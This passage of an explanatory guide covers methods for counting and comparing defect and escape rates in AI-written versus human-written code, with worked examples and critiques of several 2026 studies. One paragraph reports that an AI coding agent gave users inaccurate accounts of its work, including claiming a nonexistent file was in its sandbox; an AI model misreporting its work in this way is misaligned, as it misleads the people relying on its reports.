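| Labelled human | 7,600 | 180 | 2.4% |

AI work appears to have twice the defect rate of human work. The authorship label misses 40% of AI work whether or not it is defective, and the defect label misses 40% of defects whether a human or an AI wrote the code, so each kind of error is non-differential on its own. If the two kinds of error were independent, the ratio of the apparent defect rates would be 1.

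If errors in the authorship labels are independent of errors in the defect labels, the team can correct authorship first and then the defect rate within each group. If the two kinds of error may share a cause, the team has to check both labels on the same changes. It can then treat defective AI work, sound AI work, defective human work and sound human work as four categories, and correct them together with a four-by-four matrix.

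### A procedure for correcting a comparison

1. **Freeze the labels.** Save the authorship labels as they stood before anyone investigated the defects. If that is no longer possible, treat the labels as differential.
2. **Sample.** Choose changes at random from the defective and sound groups separately, and take a large share of the defective ones.
3. **Verify authorship separately for each group.** Use transcripts or developers' accounts, and hide from the checker which changes are defective. Calculate a sensitivity and specificity for defective changes and another pair for sound ones.
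4. **Verify the defect labels.** Have someone look for undiscovered defects in the sound sample and false reports in the defective one, with equal effort for AI and human work.
5. **Correct the counts.** Apply the matrix to each group with its own values, then correct the defect rates. Investigate any negative count before going further.
6. **Report a range.** Publish the uncorrected rates, the corrected rates and the 95% range from the probabilistic bias analysis, along with the counts from the validation sample so that others can repeat the calculation.

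## Computing escape rates for mixed human and AI work

The escape rate for AI work is the number of AI-introduced errors that got past every check, divided by all known AI-introduced errors. The rate for human work is calculated the same way. A team therefore has to know whether a human or AI introduced each error, both those it caught and those it missed.

Suppose a team knows of 200 defects in a release:

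| Origin | Known defects | Escaped | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 90 | 18 | 20% |
| Human | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| Mixed or unknown | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 200 | 50 | 25% |

Teams usually investigate escapes but forget the errors that a test or reviewer caught, because someone fixed those in minutes. If this team had traced every escape but recognised only half of the 72 AI errors its checks caught, and recorded the rest as human, the AI escape rate would be 18/54, or 33%, and the human rate would be 12/96, or 12.5%.

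### Counting mixed and unknown defects

Even with those labels right, 50 defects have no single known origin, so either AI or human defects could have the higher escape rate. If AI introduced the 20 that escaped and people introduced the 30 that didn't, the AI rate is 38/110 (35%) and the human rate is 12/90 (13%). If it was the other way round, the AI rate is 18/120 (15%) and the human rate is 32/80 (40%).

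| Rule for the 50 defects | AI escape rate | Human escape rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 18/90 = 20% | 12/60 = 20% |
| Split them equally | 28/115 = 24% | 22/85 = 26% |
| Count them under both | 38/140 = 27% | 32/110 = 29% |
| Report bounds | 15% to 35% | 13% to 40% |

Excluding the 50 defects of unknown origin gives two rates that are both below the team's overall 25%. This will often happen, because defects of unknown origin are likely to include a disproportionate number of escapes. The author of an error caught in review is usually still available, while an escape may be found after the session files are gone.

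Splitting keeps the total at 200, but the equal shares are arbitrary. Counting a mixed defect, such as the rounding bug, under both origins is reasonable, but the two groups then add up to 250 defects, so the team has to publish the overlap. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) reports this overlap for agents' pull requests that received AI review. The same AI product that wrote the pull request reviewed 208,145 of them, a different AI product reviewed 45,269, and a flag marks the 4,773 that are in both groups.

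Counting a defect under both origins makes less sense when its origin is unknown, because it may well have only one. Bounds suit unknown defects better, and they get much narrower once the team separates unknown defects from mixed ones. Suppose 40 of the 50 are mixed (16 escaped) and only 10 are unknown (4 escaped). With the mixed defects in their own row, the AI rate is between 18/96 and 22/94, or 19% to 23%, and the human rate is between 12/66 and 16/64, or 18% to 25%.

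The choice of rule doesn't always matter. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) examined 5,303 commits that modified recently merged code, to see whether people or agents made them. About a tenth of the commits changed code from more than one group of authors. Counting these under every group, or dropping them, changed no agent share by more than 2.7 percentage points. In the invented release, the rule matters a great deal because the unresolved group makes up a quarter of all defects and escapes twice as often as the rest.

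### Errors that an agent fixes before committing

The denominator also depends on when the team starts counting. Coding agents often write code, run tests and fix failures before they commit, so the version history shows only the corrected code.

*Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) measured this in Extractor, a program that recovers the formats of messages that Apple's software exchanges. Claude wrote all 21,000 lines of the program's code and all of its test suite, which is about the same size, in 25 sessions from 678 user instructions.

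Leith's tool searched the session transcripts for failed test runs that were followed by at least one edit and then a passing run on an overlapping set of tests. Some of these sequences did not come from errors, because Claude had broken the code on purpose to check that a test would fail. Leith had Claude read each sequence to separate defects from deliberate breaks, and a person checked every sequence it classed as a defect and corrected two mistakes.

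| Result of the code-generation event | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 90 | 85.7% |
| Error in a new test or its data | 8 | 7.6% |
| Error in production logic | 4 | 3.8% |
| Existing test not updated after a correct change | 3 | 2.9% |
| All | 105 | 100% |

Of 105 events, 15 (14.3%) contained an error that Claude fixed before any commit, but only 4 of the 15 involved code that users would run. With so few events, the true share of events with an error in such code could be from about 1.5% to 9% (95% interval, calculated here). The data also come from only one project, and some transcripts were lost because the tool deletes them after 30 days by default.

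These figures include only errors that made a test fail. Claude wrote both the tests and the code, so the same misunderstanding could easily be in both. An agent that assumes the shop rounds item by item would write a test expecting $13.38, and code with the rounding bug would pass it.

Leith also checked what Claude told the user during the work. About 94% of its simple factual statements were accurate, as were about 89% of its diagnoses of what had caused a problem. More than a fifth of its replies contained at least one false statement. In one, Claude said that a missing file was in its own sandbox, when the file had never existed. These errors are another reason to check an agent's account of an error against the transcript.

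Suppose the team in the example starts reading transcripts and finds 60 more AI errors that the agents had fixed before committing. The AI escape rate falls from 20% (18/90) to 12% (18/150), although users receive the same software. If the 60 have the same mix as Leith's 15, only 16 are in production logic. Adding only those 16 to the original 90 gives a rate of 17% (18/106).

The human rate stays at 20% because nobody logs the mistakes that developers notice and fix while typing. Leith knows of no human baseline for these mistakes. A comparison should therefore start at a point that both kinds of work pass through in the same way, such as the opening of the pull request, and exclude errors fixed earlier. Those earlier fixes are still worth recording separately because they show how much the agent depends on its tests.

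That starting point leaves out a lot of AI output. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of real coding sessions, only about 60% of the code agents produced survived into users' commits. The count should still include pull requests that nobody merged. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that 45% of pull requests reviewed only by AI were merged, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by people. If a team looks only at merged code, it leaves errors that led to a rejection out of the denominator, and the escape rate looks too high.

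Clinical notes have the same asymmetry. An auditor can count every error a clinician removed from an AI scribe's draft because the draft is saved, but a clinician who types a note from scratch normally leaves no draft to compare.

### Automated reviewers

An AI reviewer can change the escape rate without any change in how people or agents write code. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers old pull requests with bugs that people had since confirmed. In its five most important comments, the best reviewer identified 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and 64.2% of those that people had found only afterwards. Its overall score was 71.9%, while a model from five months earlier scored 47.7%. The AI reviewers did considerably worse on a large company's private code, where bugs more often depended on knowledge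 of the project.

If the example team had run such a reviewer on AI changes only, and fixed everything it found, about 6 of the 18 AI escapes would have remained. The AI rate would be 7%, and the human rate would still be 20%. Users would benefit, but the gap between the rates would come from the reviewer, not from who wrote the changes. A team that switches to a better reviewer halfway through the year should report the two periods separately.

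The team should also count an error as caught only if it was gone before release, because an error can remain after a reviewer comments on it. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a general review by GitHub Copilot did not significantly change how often two AI models repaired defective pull requests.

If a reviewer fixes an error directly and the developer then squashes the commits, the error disappears from the history. The reviewer should log each repair as a caught error that belongs to the original author. Any new error the repair introduces belongs to the reviewer. Such errors are not rare. Beale (2026), in *Security Fix Dynamics*, found that fixes in the Linux kernel attracted 1.14 times as many follow-up fixes as ordinary commits of the same size and age.

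### Later changes that erase or copy an error

An agent that rewrites a module can remove an error nobody had noticed, so the error is never counted even though it was in the released product. Automated code scans can detect some of these cases. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* checks whether each AI-introduced issue is still in the project's latest version and counts those that are gone as not surviving. These include issues removed by accident as well as those repaired deliberately, so the result doesn't show how many issues anyone caught.

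A later change can also finish a job instead of correcting an escape. Rahman and colleagues read 20 commits in which Devin changed its own merged code, and judged that 14 belonged to the original piece of work or to a series of similar changes. They judged the same of 6 of the 20 Copilot commits they read. A team that counts every change soon after merging as a repair will overcount the escapes of an agent that spreads its work over several merges.

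Agents also copy errors. *Comment Traps* (2025) found that AI assistants produced more defects when the file contained faulty code that had been commented out, so that it no longer ran but could still be read. Suppose a developer makes a new error, an agent copies it into four other functions, and all five faults escape. If we count every location, the AI rate rises to 22/94, or 23%. It stays at 20% if we count only the original error, and only the human rate rises, to 13/61, or 21%.

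Counting original errors is better for deciding what to prevent, as long as the record also shows how many times each error was copied and by whom. Otherwise an agent that spreads other people's mistakes would look harmless.

### Unequal human review

Human and AI changes don't get the same review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. They found no recorded review for 61% of the 33,596 agent pull requests they examined in popular open-source projects. They then compared agents with people in projects that had pull requests from both.

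| Same projects | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Any recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Any human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Of those reviewed: AI only | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| Of those reviewed: people only | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Of those reviewed: both | 34.3% | 21.9% |

People took part about equally often in ag ' and humans' pull requests, but their comments differed. On agents' pull requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on humans' pull requests. Excluding these instructions and commands to automated systems leaves about 43 review comments by people per 100 agent pull requests and 74 per 100 human ones (calculated here). The remaining comments include some as brief as "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

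Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, and a maintainer who reads code without commenting leaves no record. Other evidence is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human level of about 14% by early 2026.

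Agarwal and colleagues also found that the developer who started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent pull requests. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

AI and human errors can escape at different rates even if they are equally easy to catch, because they may get different kinds of review. Suppose careful review misses 10% of errors and light review misses 40%, whoever wrote the code. If 80 of 100 AI errors get light review and 20 get careful review, 34 escape. If 20 of 100 human errors get light review and 80 get careful review, 16 escape. The team should compare AI and human work within each kind of review. Here the rates would match, and the team would know to change how it assigns reviewers.

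### Errors that have not surfaced yet

Recent code looks better than it is because some of its faults haven't been found yet. Many faults are fixed within a day or a week, but most of the others last for months or years, according to *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025). In Beale's kernel data, 1,000 fixes had received 24 follow-up fixes after 30 days, 52 after 180 days and 84 after three years.

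Suppose checks catch 80 of the 100 errors in some code, and the other 20 are discovered over three years on the kernel's schedule. After 30 days the team knows of about 6 escapes, so the measured escape rate is 6/86, or 7%. After three years it is 20%. A company that compares this year's AI code with older human code could mistake that difference for an improvement.

The remedy is to follow every change for the same length of time and leave out those too recent to have been followed that long. *Who Finishes the Job?* does this with a 30-day period, which excluded 67 of its 130 pull requests by Claude Code. Thirty days is convenient but short. If errors surface at the pace seen in the kernel, 30 days captures under a third of those that surface within three years, while 180 days captures 62%.

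The changes should also come from the same months, because people can start finding errors faster. In the third quarter of 2026, kernel code more than six months old received fixes at about three times its historical rate, after Beale allowed for better record-keeping. People were finding more of the old code's existing faults, very probably with the help of AI. Meanwhile, fixes less than a month old received follow-ups at about half the earlier rate, perhaps because attention had moved to older code. A 30-day escape rate from 2026 is therefore not comparable with one from 2024.

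Which errors become known depends partly on who searches for them. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 projects at the start of 2025 and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. It estimates that maintainers would fix 7,200 to 9,400 of the bugs present at that date within ten years. AI agents searching the same code found at most 21% of the 2,457, yet about 85% of what they reported seemed to be real bugs. Faulty arithmetic and comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. A team that has an agent search for bugs should report the agent's findings separately from those of users.

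### What to report instead of one rate

A table of counts lets readers apply their own rules. This table divides the 200 defects by where they were found and covers each change for 180 days. The totals for changes delivered are invented.

| | AI | Human | Mixed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by tests on the pull request | 40 | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Caught by AI review | 20 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Caught by human review | 12 | 18 | 11 | 3 |
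| Escaped | 18 | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| Changes delivered | 3,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 200 |
| Escapes per 1,000 changes | 6 | 12 | 32 | 20 |

The 60 errors that agents fixed before committing belong in a note below the table, marked as having no human equivalent. The team should also state that the origin is unknown for 5% of known defects and 8% of escapes, and give the escape-rate bounds from the narrower calculation above (19% to 23% for AI, 18% to 25% for people).

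Escapes per 1,000 changes is the most useful figure for anyone who depends on the software, and it stays the same however many early catches the team logs. In this example, AI and human errors escape at the same rate, but human changes have twice as many escapes per change because they contained more errors to begin with. The escape rates alone don't show that difference. Assigning the changes and escapes of unknown origin in the most extreme ways gives 5.6 to 7.3 escapes per 1,000 changes for AI and 10 to 16 for people, so AI has the lower figure however they are assigned.

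However, changes differ in size and risk. Beale found that the number of follow-up fixes rose with roughly the 0.7 power of the number of lines changed, so a fix ten times as large had about five times as many. Counting per change therefore favours whoever makes small changes, and counting per line does the opposite. The team should compare changes of similar size that do similar work.

Mixed changes have the highest escape rate in the table, at 32 escapes per 1,000. The team should first examine what people leave out of their requests and what agents guess. It would have missed this problem if it had excluded mixed work to get a clean comparison.

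## Judging published comparisons of AI and human error rates

Several studies have compared AI and human changes in open-source projects, and they disagree about which kind causes more trouble. The census by Khosravani and Mockus is favourable to agents, and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) is more mildly favourable. *Who Finishes the Job?* and a study by Xia and Miller both found that agents' changes need more repairs. Rahman and colleagues measured how long merged lines last before someone modifies them, and their results for the same lines differed depending on the analysis.

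| Study | Data | How it identifies AI work | Outcome | Agents compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khosravani and Mockus | Commits by three agents and by people in the same projects | Bot accounts, message signatures, name suffixes | An AI commit was the last change to a file before a human bug fix | 0.33 to 0.56 times as often as expected |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | 2,275 merged pull requests per group, Python projects | Branch names, a bot account, trailers | SZZ traces a bug to the pull request | Slightly lower, significant in one of four periods |
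| *Who Finishes the Job?* | 2,012 agent and 4,063 human merged pull requests | AIDev's labels | A verified fix within 30 days | 1.62 times the odds (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39) |
| Xia and Miller | Lines added in 182 repositories | One label for all agents | A bug fix changes or deletes the line | 1.49 times the rate |
| Rahman and colleagues | 644,177 lines in 215 repositories | AIDev's labels | Any later change to the line | Devin: depends on the analysis. Other agents: mostly later |

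Three of the five took their agents' pull requests from AIDev, so the disagreement probably owes more to the methods than to the code.

### Whose fixes count

Khosravani and Mockus examined bug fixes made by people and checked who had last changed the same file. Claude Code had made that last change 0.33 times as often as its share of each project's commits would predict. The ratio was 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider. The researchers read this as evidence against the idea that AI commits systematically introduce more defects.

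The comparison is weak evidence because it leaves out the bugs that agents fixed. Suppose a project makes 1,000 commits before it adopts an agent and 1,000 afterwards, and the agent makes half of the later ones, or 25% of the total. Suppose also that the agent and the people are equally reliable, and that bug fixes make up 40% of the commits by each. People then make 400 fixes before adoption and 200 after it. An agent's commit comes just before half of the later 200, which is 100 of the 600 human fixes, or 17%. Dividing that by the agent's 25% share of all commits gives a ratio of 0.67, although the agent's work is no better than anyone else's. Including the agent's own 200 fixes would bring the ratio to 1.

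Khosravani and Mockus also compared their method with line-level SZZ on 357 cases, and the two methods gave the same origin for the bug, AI or human, in 99% of them. But line-level SZZ attributed only 1.1% of these bugs to AI, so labeling every bug "human" would have matched it about as often. Their figures for reverts, which are commits that undo an earlier one, don't depend on tracing bugs to their origin. People and agents reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human commits in the same projects, but for OpenHands the agent's rate was higher (1.38%, against 1.03% for human commits).

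*Who Finishes the Job?* seems to have the opposite problem. It searched only the pull requests in its own agent and human groups for later ones that repaired a merged one, and an AI judge decided whether each candidate did so. When a person checked 30 of the judge's confirmed fixes in each group, 27 were real. The fixes it found are therefore mostly real, but it could have missed fixes made in pull requests outside those groups.

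The human group appears to be a small sample, with 5,044 merged pull requests from about six months of work in popular projects. By comparison, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues collected more than 200,000 closed pull requests without signs of the five agents from just 489 Python projects in about a year. A fix that a person made in a pull request outside the sample would not be counted.

Missing human pull requests would hide more fixes to human work than to agents' work, because people make most of the fixes to human work. Suppose 1,000 agent changes and 1,000 human changes each receive 40 fixes, and agents make 20 of the fixes to agents' changes and 4 of the fixes to people's. If the dataset has every agent pull request but only half of the human ones, the study finds 30 fixes to agents' changes and 22 to people's. Agents' changes then appear to need 36% more fixes, although the true numbers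 are equal. Applying the same search rules to both groups, as the study did, doesn't remove this bias.

Another result supports the same conclusion. *Who Finishes the Job?* reports that the agent that wrote the original change also made 69.6% of the fixes. Rahman and colleagues looked up the pull request behind each later change on GitHub and found that agents made only 13% of the pull requests that followed up on most agents' code within 30 days, and 26% for Devin's. They counted all changes, not only fixes, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but missing human pull requests would produce a gap like this.

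### A noisy way of finding bugs

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues avoided that problem by mining the projects' histories. They sampled equal numbers of merged agent and human pull requests from the same repositories, and divided the time each repository had used agents into four equal periods. SZZ linked a smaller share of agents' pull requests to bugs in every period, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last period, and its size was negligible even then.

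The study acknowledges that its SZZ tool, PyDriller, had a precision of only 0.39 and a recall of 0.67 in earlier tests. False alarms in both groups make their error rates look more similar. If 10% of people's pull requests and 20% of agents' really introduced a bug, a tool that performed this way on the human group would flag about 17% and 23% (calculated here), so a twofold difference would appear as a ratio of 1.3. The study's results are therefore compatible with a sizeable difference in either direction.

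It also reports that fewer of the agents' pull requests introduced bugs in later periods, and suggests that reviewers gained experience or the agents improved. Either may be true, but people had also had less time to find bugs in the later pull requests.

### What is in each group

Agents and people do different work. New features made up 43.0% of agents' pull requests in AIDev and 29.4% of human ones, according to Khosravani and Mockus. If 5% of feature pull requests and 2% of all others needed a fix, whoever wrote them, the rates would be 3.3% for agents and 2.9% for people. A difference in task mix like this could explain a small part of the 1.62 in *Who Finishes the Job?* Difficulty may matter more. Within a repository, an agent's pull request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix, and the comparison with people doesn't adjust for the number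 of commits.

The human group can also contain AI work. Rahman and colleagues examined 200 pull requests labeled as human in the AIDev dataset and estimated that AI had visibly written the code or the description in 5.5% of them. Correcting for this would only raise the ratio of fix rates in *Who Finishes the Job?* from 1.57 to 1.63. AI use that leaves no trace could be far more common, but it would usually make the two groups look more alike, so it can't easily explain why studies find differences in opposite directions.

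Ordinary automation is a bigger worry. In the same check, bots had opened an estimated 21% of the "human" pull requests, many of them to update the outside packages a project uses. Such updates often change only package lists, which *Who Finishes the Job?* excluded from its search for fixes. If its human group had the same share of bots and none of their changes counted as needing a fix, the rate for real people would be 2.96% instead of 2.34%, and the ratio would fall to 1.24.

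### When people look, and for how long

All of these error counts include only faults that someone noticed and repaired, and none of the studies measured whether people searched AI and human work equally hard. The timing of repairs can also differ. Rahman and colleagues found that Devin typically returned to its own code within 2.8 days of the merge, while Copilot took 42 days.

A short follow-up period can reverse a result. For the agents other than Devin, Rahman and colleagues estimated that lines were modified at 1.20 times the human rate in the first 30 days, with a wide interval (0.67 to 2.15), and at 0.45 times the human rate between 30 and 90 days (0.23 to 0.90). These rates include all changes, not just repairs. Even so, a study that stops after 30 days might report that agents' code changes sooner than human code, when five months of follow-up might show that it lasts longer.

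### Eighty-eight analyses of the same lines

Rahman and colleagues tested how much such choices matter. They used a hazard ratio to compare the lines that agents and people added in 2,794 merged pull requests. This ratio is the rate at which someone modifies agents' surviving lines, divided by the same rate for human lines. A ratio below 1 means that agents' lines last longer. The ratio isn't an error rate, since people also change good code to add features.

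The researchers identified nine choices that earlier studies had made differently. Combining the choices that define the lines of code and the comparison gave 88 analyses. Half covered Devin, which developers give whole tasks, and half covered Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which the researchers grouped as human-supervised.

Code from the human-supervised agents lasted longer than human code in 24 of the 44 analyses, showed no significant difference in 19 and was modified sooner in one. This is more than chance would produce, according to a test in which the researchers shuffled the authorship labels. Most of the difference comes from Copilot, which has a ratio of 0.65 within the same repositories (interval 0.46 to 0.95). The intervals for the other three agents all include 1.

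Devin's results depend on how its code is weighted. The ratio is 0.90 when every line counts equally, 1.19 when every pull request does, and 1.56 when every block of consecutive lines does. Counting by line makes Devin's code look durable because of one pull request to a project called pdfme. It added 36,537 lines, 42% of all Devin's lines in the data, and developers later modified only 4.8% of the lines it added.

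The treatment of uncertainty matters even more. Lines in one repository tend to change together, for example when a developer deletes a file, so 644,177 lines carry much less information than the same number of independent lines would. Treating them as independent made the confidence intervals about 50 times too narrow, and 15 of the 22 analyses that compared Devin with people across all repositories found that Devin's code was modified sooner. After allowing for clustering by repository, only three found this, which is no more than would be expected by chance.

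None of the 22 analyses found a difference between Devin's code and human code when they compared code only within repositories. But only 31 repositories contained both, so the test could reliably detect a difference only if Devin's lines changed at less than 0.32 times or more than 3.13 times the human rate. If Devin's lines changed at twice the human rate, this comparison would probably miss it.

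Clustering could also affect the interval in *Who Finishes the Job?*, which compares agents and people within repositories but does not say whether the interval allows for similar outcomes within the same repository. If clustering doubled the variance of the estimate, the interval would run from about 0.9 to 2.8 and include 1 (calculated here).

Rahman and colleagues turned their results into a checklist. This table gives their main recommendation for each of the nine choices.

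| Choice | Recommendation | Effect in their data |
|---|---|---|
| How to follow a line | Track the line through moves and renames, not by its line number | Only 36% of the modifications found by line number were real |
| Which files to keep | Leave out third-party and generated code | The share of human lines modified fell from 46.5% to 25.0% |
| What to count | Report results per line and per pull request | Devin's ratio moved from below 1 to above 1 |
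| What counts as a modification | Add an analysis that ignores renaming and formatting | 18.8% of edits to a line's content changed only spacing |
| Why someone changed the code | Use an AI classifier checked against human labels | Only keyword rules found a difference for Devin |
| Which code to compare | Compare within repositories | Devin's ratio was 0.90 across repositories and 1.06 within them |
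| How to calculate uncertainty | Allow for clustering by repository | 15 "sooner" results became 3 |
| How long to follow the code | State the period and which changes it excludes | Requiring eight months moved Devin's ratio from 0.90 to 1.70 |
| Who made the later change | State the unit, the period and how the study recognises agents | Agents' share of changes to Devin's code ranged from 5.7% to 29.9% |

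The eight-month rule had such a large effect because it excluded the pdfme pull request and 141 others, not because the remaining code had longer to change. The checklist also includes testing whether a ratio changes over time and publishing the results of every reasonable analysis instead of just one.

### Telling bug fixes from other changes

A study that measures errors by looking at later code changes has to decide which changes were bug fixes. Rahman and colleagues compared keyword rules with three language models on 5,303 commits, using 618 human labels as a check. Agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's κ, was 0.38 for the keyword rules and about 0.70 for each model. Agreement between two people was 0.68.

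Rules that classify commits by keyword make predictable mistakes. They labeled one commit a bug fix because its message began "fix: update PHP SDK code style", although it only restyled 128 lines that Devin had written. The rules' labels showed that people and agents changed Devin's code for different reasons than human code, but none of the models' labels showed this difference.

The researchers then corrected the models' results by inverting a confusion matrix (a table of the models' labelling errors), as a team can do for authorship labels. They used the models' majority vote and a separate matrix for each group, and estimated that bug fixes made up 24.8% of the changes to code from human-supervised agents, 26.1% of the changes to Devin's code and 23.1% of the changes to people's code. The interval for Devin runs from 16.5% to 38.3%. These figures are not good evidence that agents' code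 attracts a larger share of bug fixes, but they don't rule it out for Devin.

Xia and Miller's result is harder to dismiss. As Rahman and colleagues describe it, the study followed lines of code from May 2025 to May 2026, compared agents with people in the same repositories and allowed for clustering. Agents' lines disappeared at about the same rate as people's (a ratio of 1.11, not significant), but bug fixes changed or removed them at 1.49 times the rate for people's lines. The classifier that identified bug fixes used rules first and a language model for unclear commit messages, and it agreed closely with human labels on 100 commits.

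When Rahman and colleagues ran a similar analysis on their own data, the ratio for bug fixes was 0.68 with keyword-first labels and 1.37 with labels from language models. Neither ratio was statistically significant, but the more reliable classifier produced the result closer to Xia and Miller's, which mildly supports their finding.

### Figures with no human group

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* used automated code scanners to examine about 302,600 AI commits, and found that 22.7% of the issues it tracked were still in the latest versions of the projects. Many flagged issues in AI code therefore last, at least for a while. But without a matching figure for human code, we can't tell from this whether AI code is worse. If 35% of comparable issues in human code survived, for example, the AI figure would be the better one.

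A fair comparison of AI and human code needs both the number of issues introduced and the number remaining, for work of the same age in the same projects. Even a matching survival rate for human code would not be enough, because survival rates, like escape rates, don't show how many issues there were to begin with.

### The age of the agents

Most of these results describe agents from 2025. The main comparison in *Who Finishes the Job?* covers changes merged by late May 2025, because each needed 30 days of follow-up before the end of June. OpenAI released Codex in May, so any Codex pull requests in the comparison come from its first weeks. Copilot had no verified fixes in this period and Cursor had only four merged pull requests, so the 1.62 figure mostly describes early Codex and Devin.

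The code Rahman and colleagues studied was in place by the end of July 2025, and the pull requests in Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' sample go up to November 2025. Xia and Miller's data are the most recent, but they pool a year of agents under one label. If the recent improvement many Anthropic staff saw in Claude's code is even partly real, none of these ratios is a safe guide to the agents teams use now.

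Repeating a study with newer agents isn't always simple either. Devin opened pull requests in only 6 of the 215 repositories in the first half of 2026, so Rahman and colleagues could not just extend their data.

### What random assignment would solve

In all five studies, developers chose which tasks to give an agent. Rahman and colleagues call for controlled studies to separate the quality of the generated code from the effects of task choice and review. If a team assigned tasks at random, the agent and the people would get similar tasks in the same projects over the same months. The team would also know who had done each task without relying on trailers.

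Randomization doesn't make people look equally hard for errors in human and AI work. The team would also have to hide each change's author from reviewers where possible, run the same tests on every change, and track all changes for the same length of time.

The number of tasks needed is a serious obstacle. If the true rates were those in *Who Finishes the Job?* (3.68% and 2.34%), an experiment would need about 2,550 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (calculated here). Searching every change for errors, including those that reviewers catch, would allow a smaller experiment. If that search found errors in 12% of AI tasks and 8% of human tasks, about 880 tasks per group would be enough.

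### Questions to ask of any comparison

1. Did the study count errors whether a person or an agent fixed them?
2. Who searched for the errors, and did they search AI and human work equally hard?
3. What does "human" include? Look for bots, unlabelled AI use and changes with mixed authorship.
4. Did agents and people do similar tasks of similar size in the same projects?
5. How often does the method blame the wrong change, and could those mistakes hide a difference or create one?
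6. Did every change have the same time for its errors to surface?
7. How many projects does the result rest on, and does it survive without the largest one?
8. What happens to the result under a second reasonable method?
9. Which agents and versions did the work, and when?
10. How big is the difference in absolute terms? Odds of 1.62 sound alarming, but the rates behind them are 37 and 23 verified fixes per 1,000 merged pull requests.
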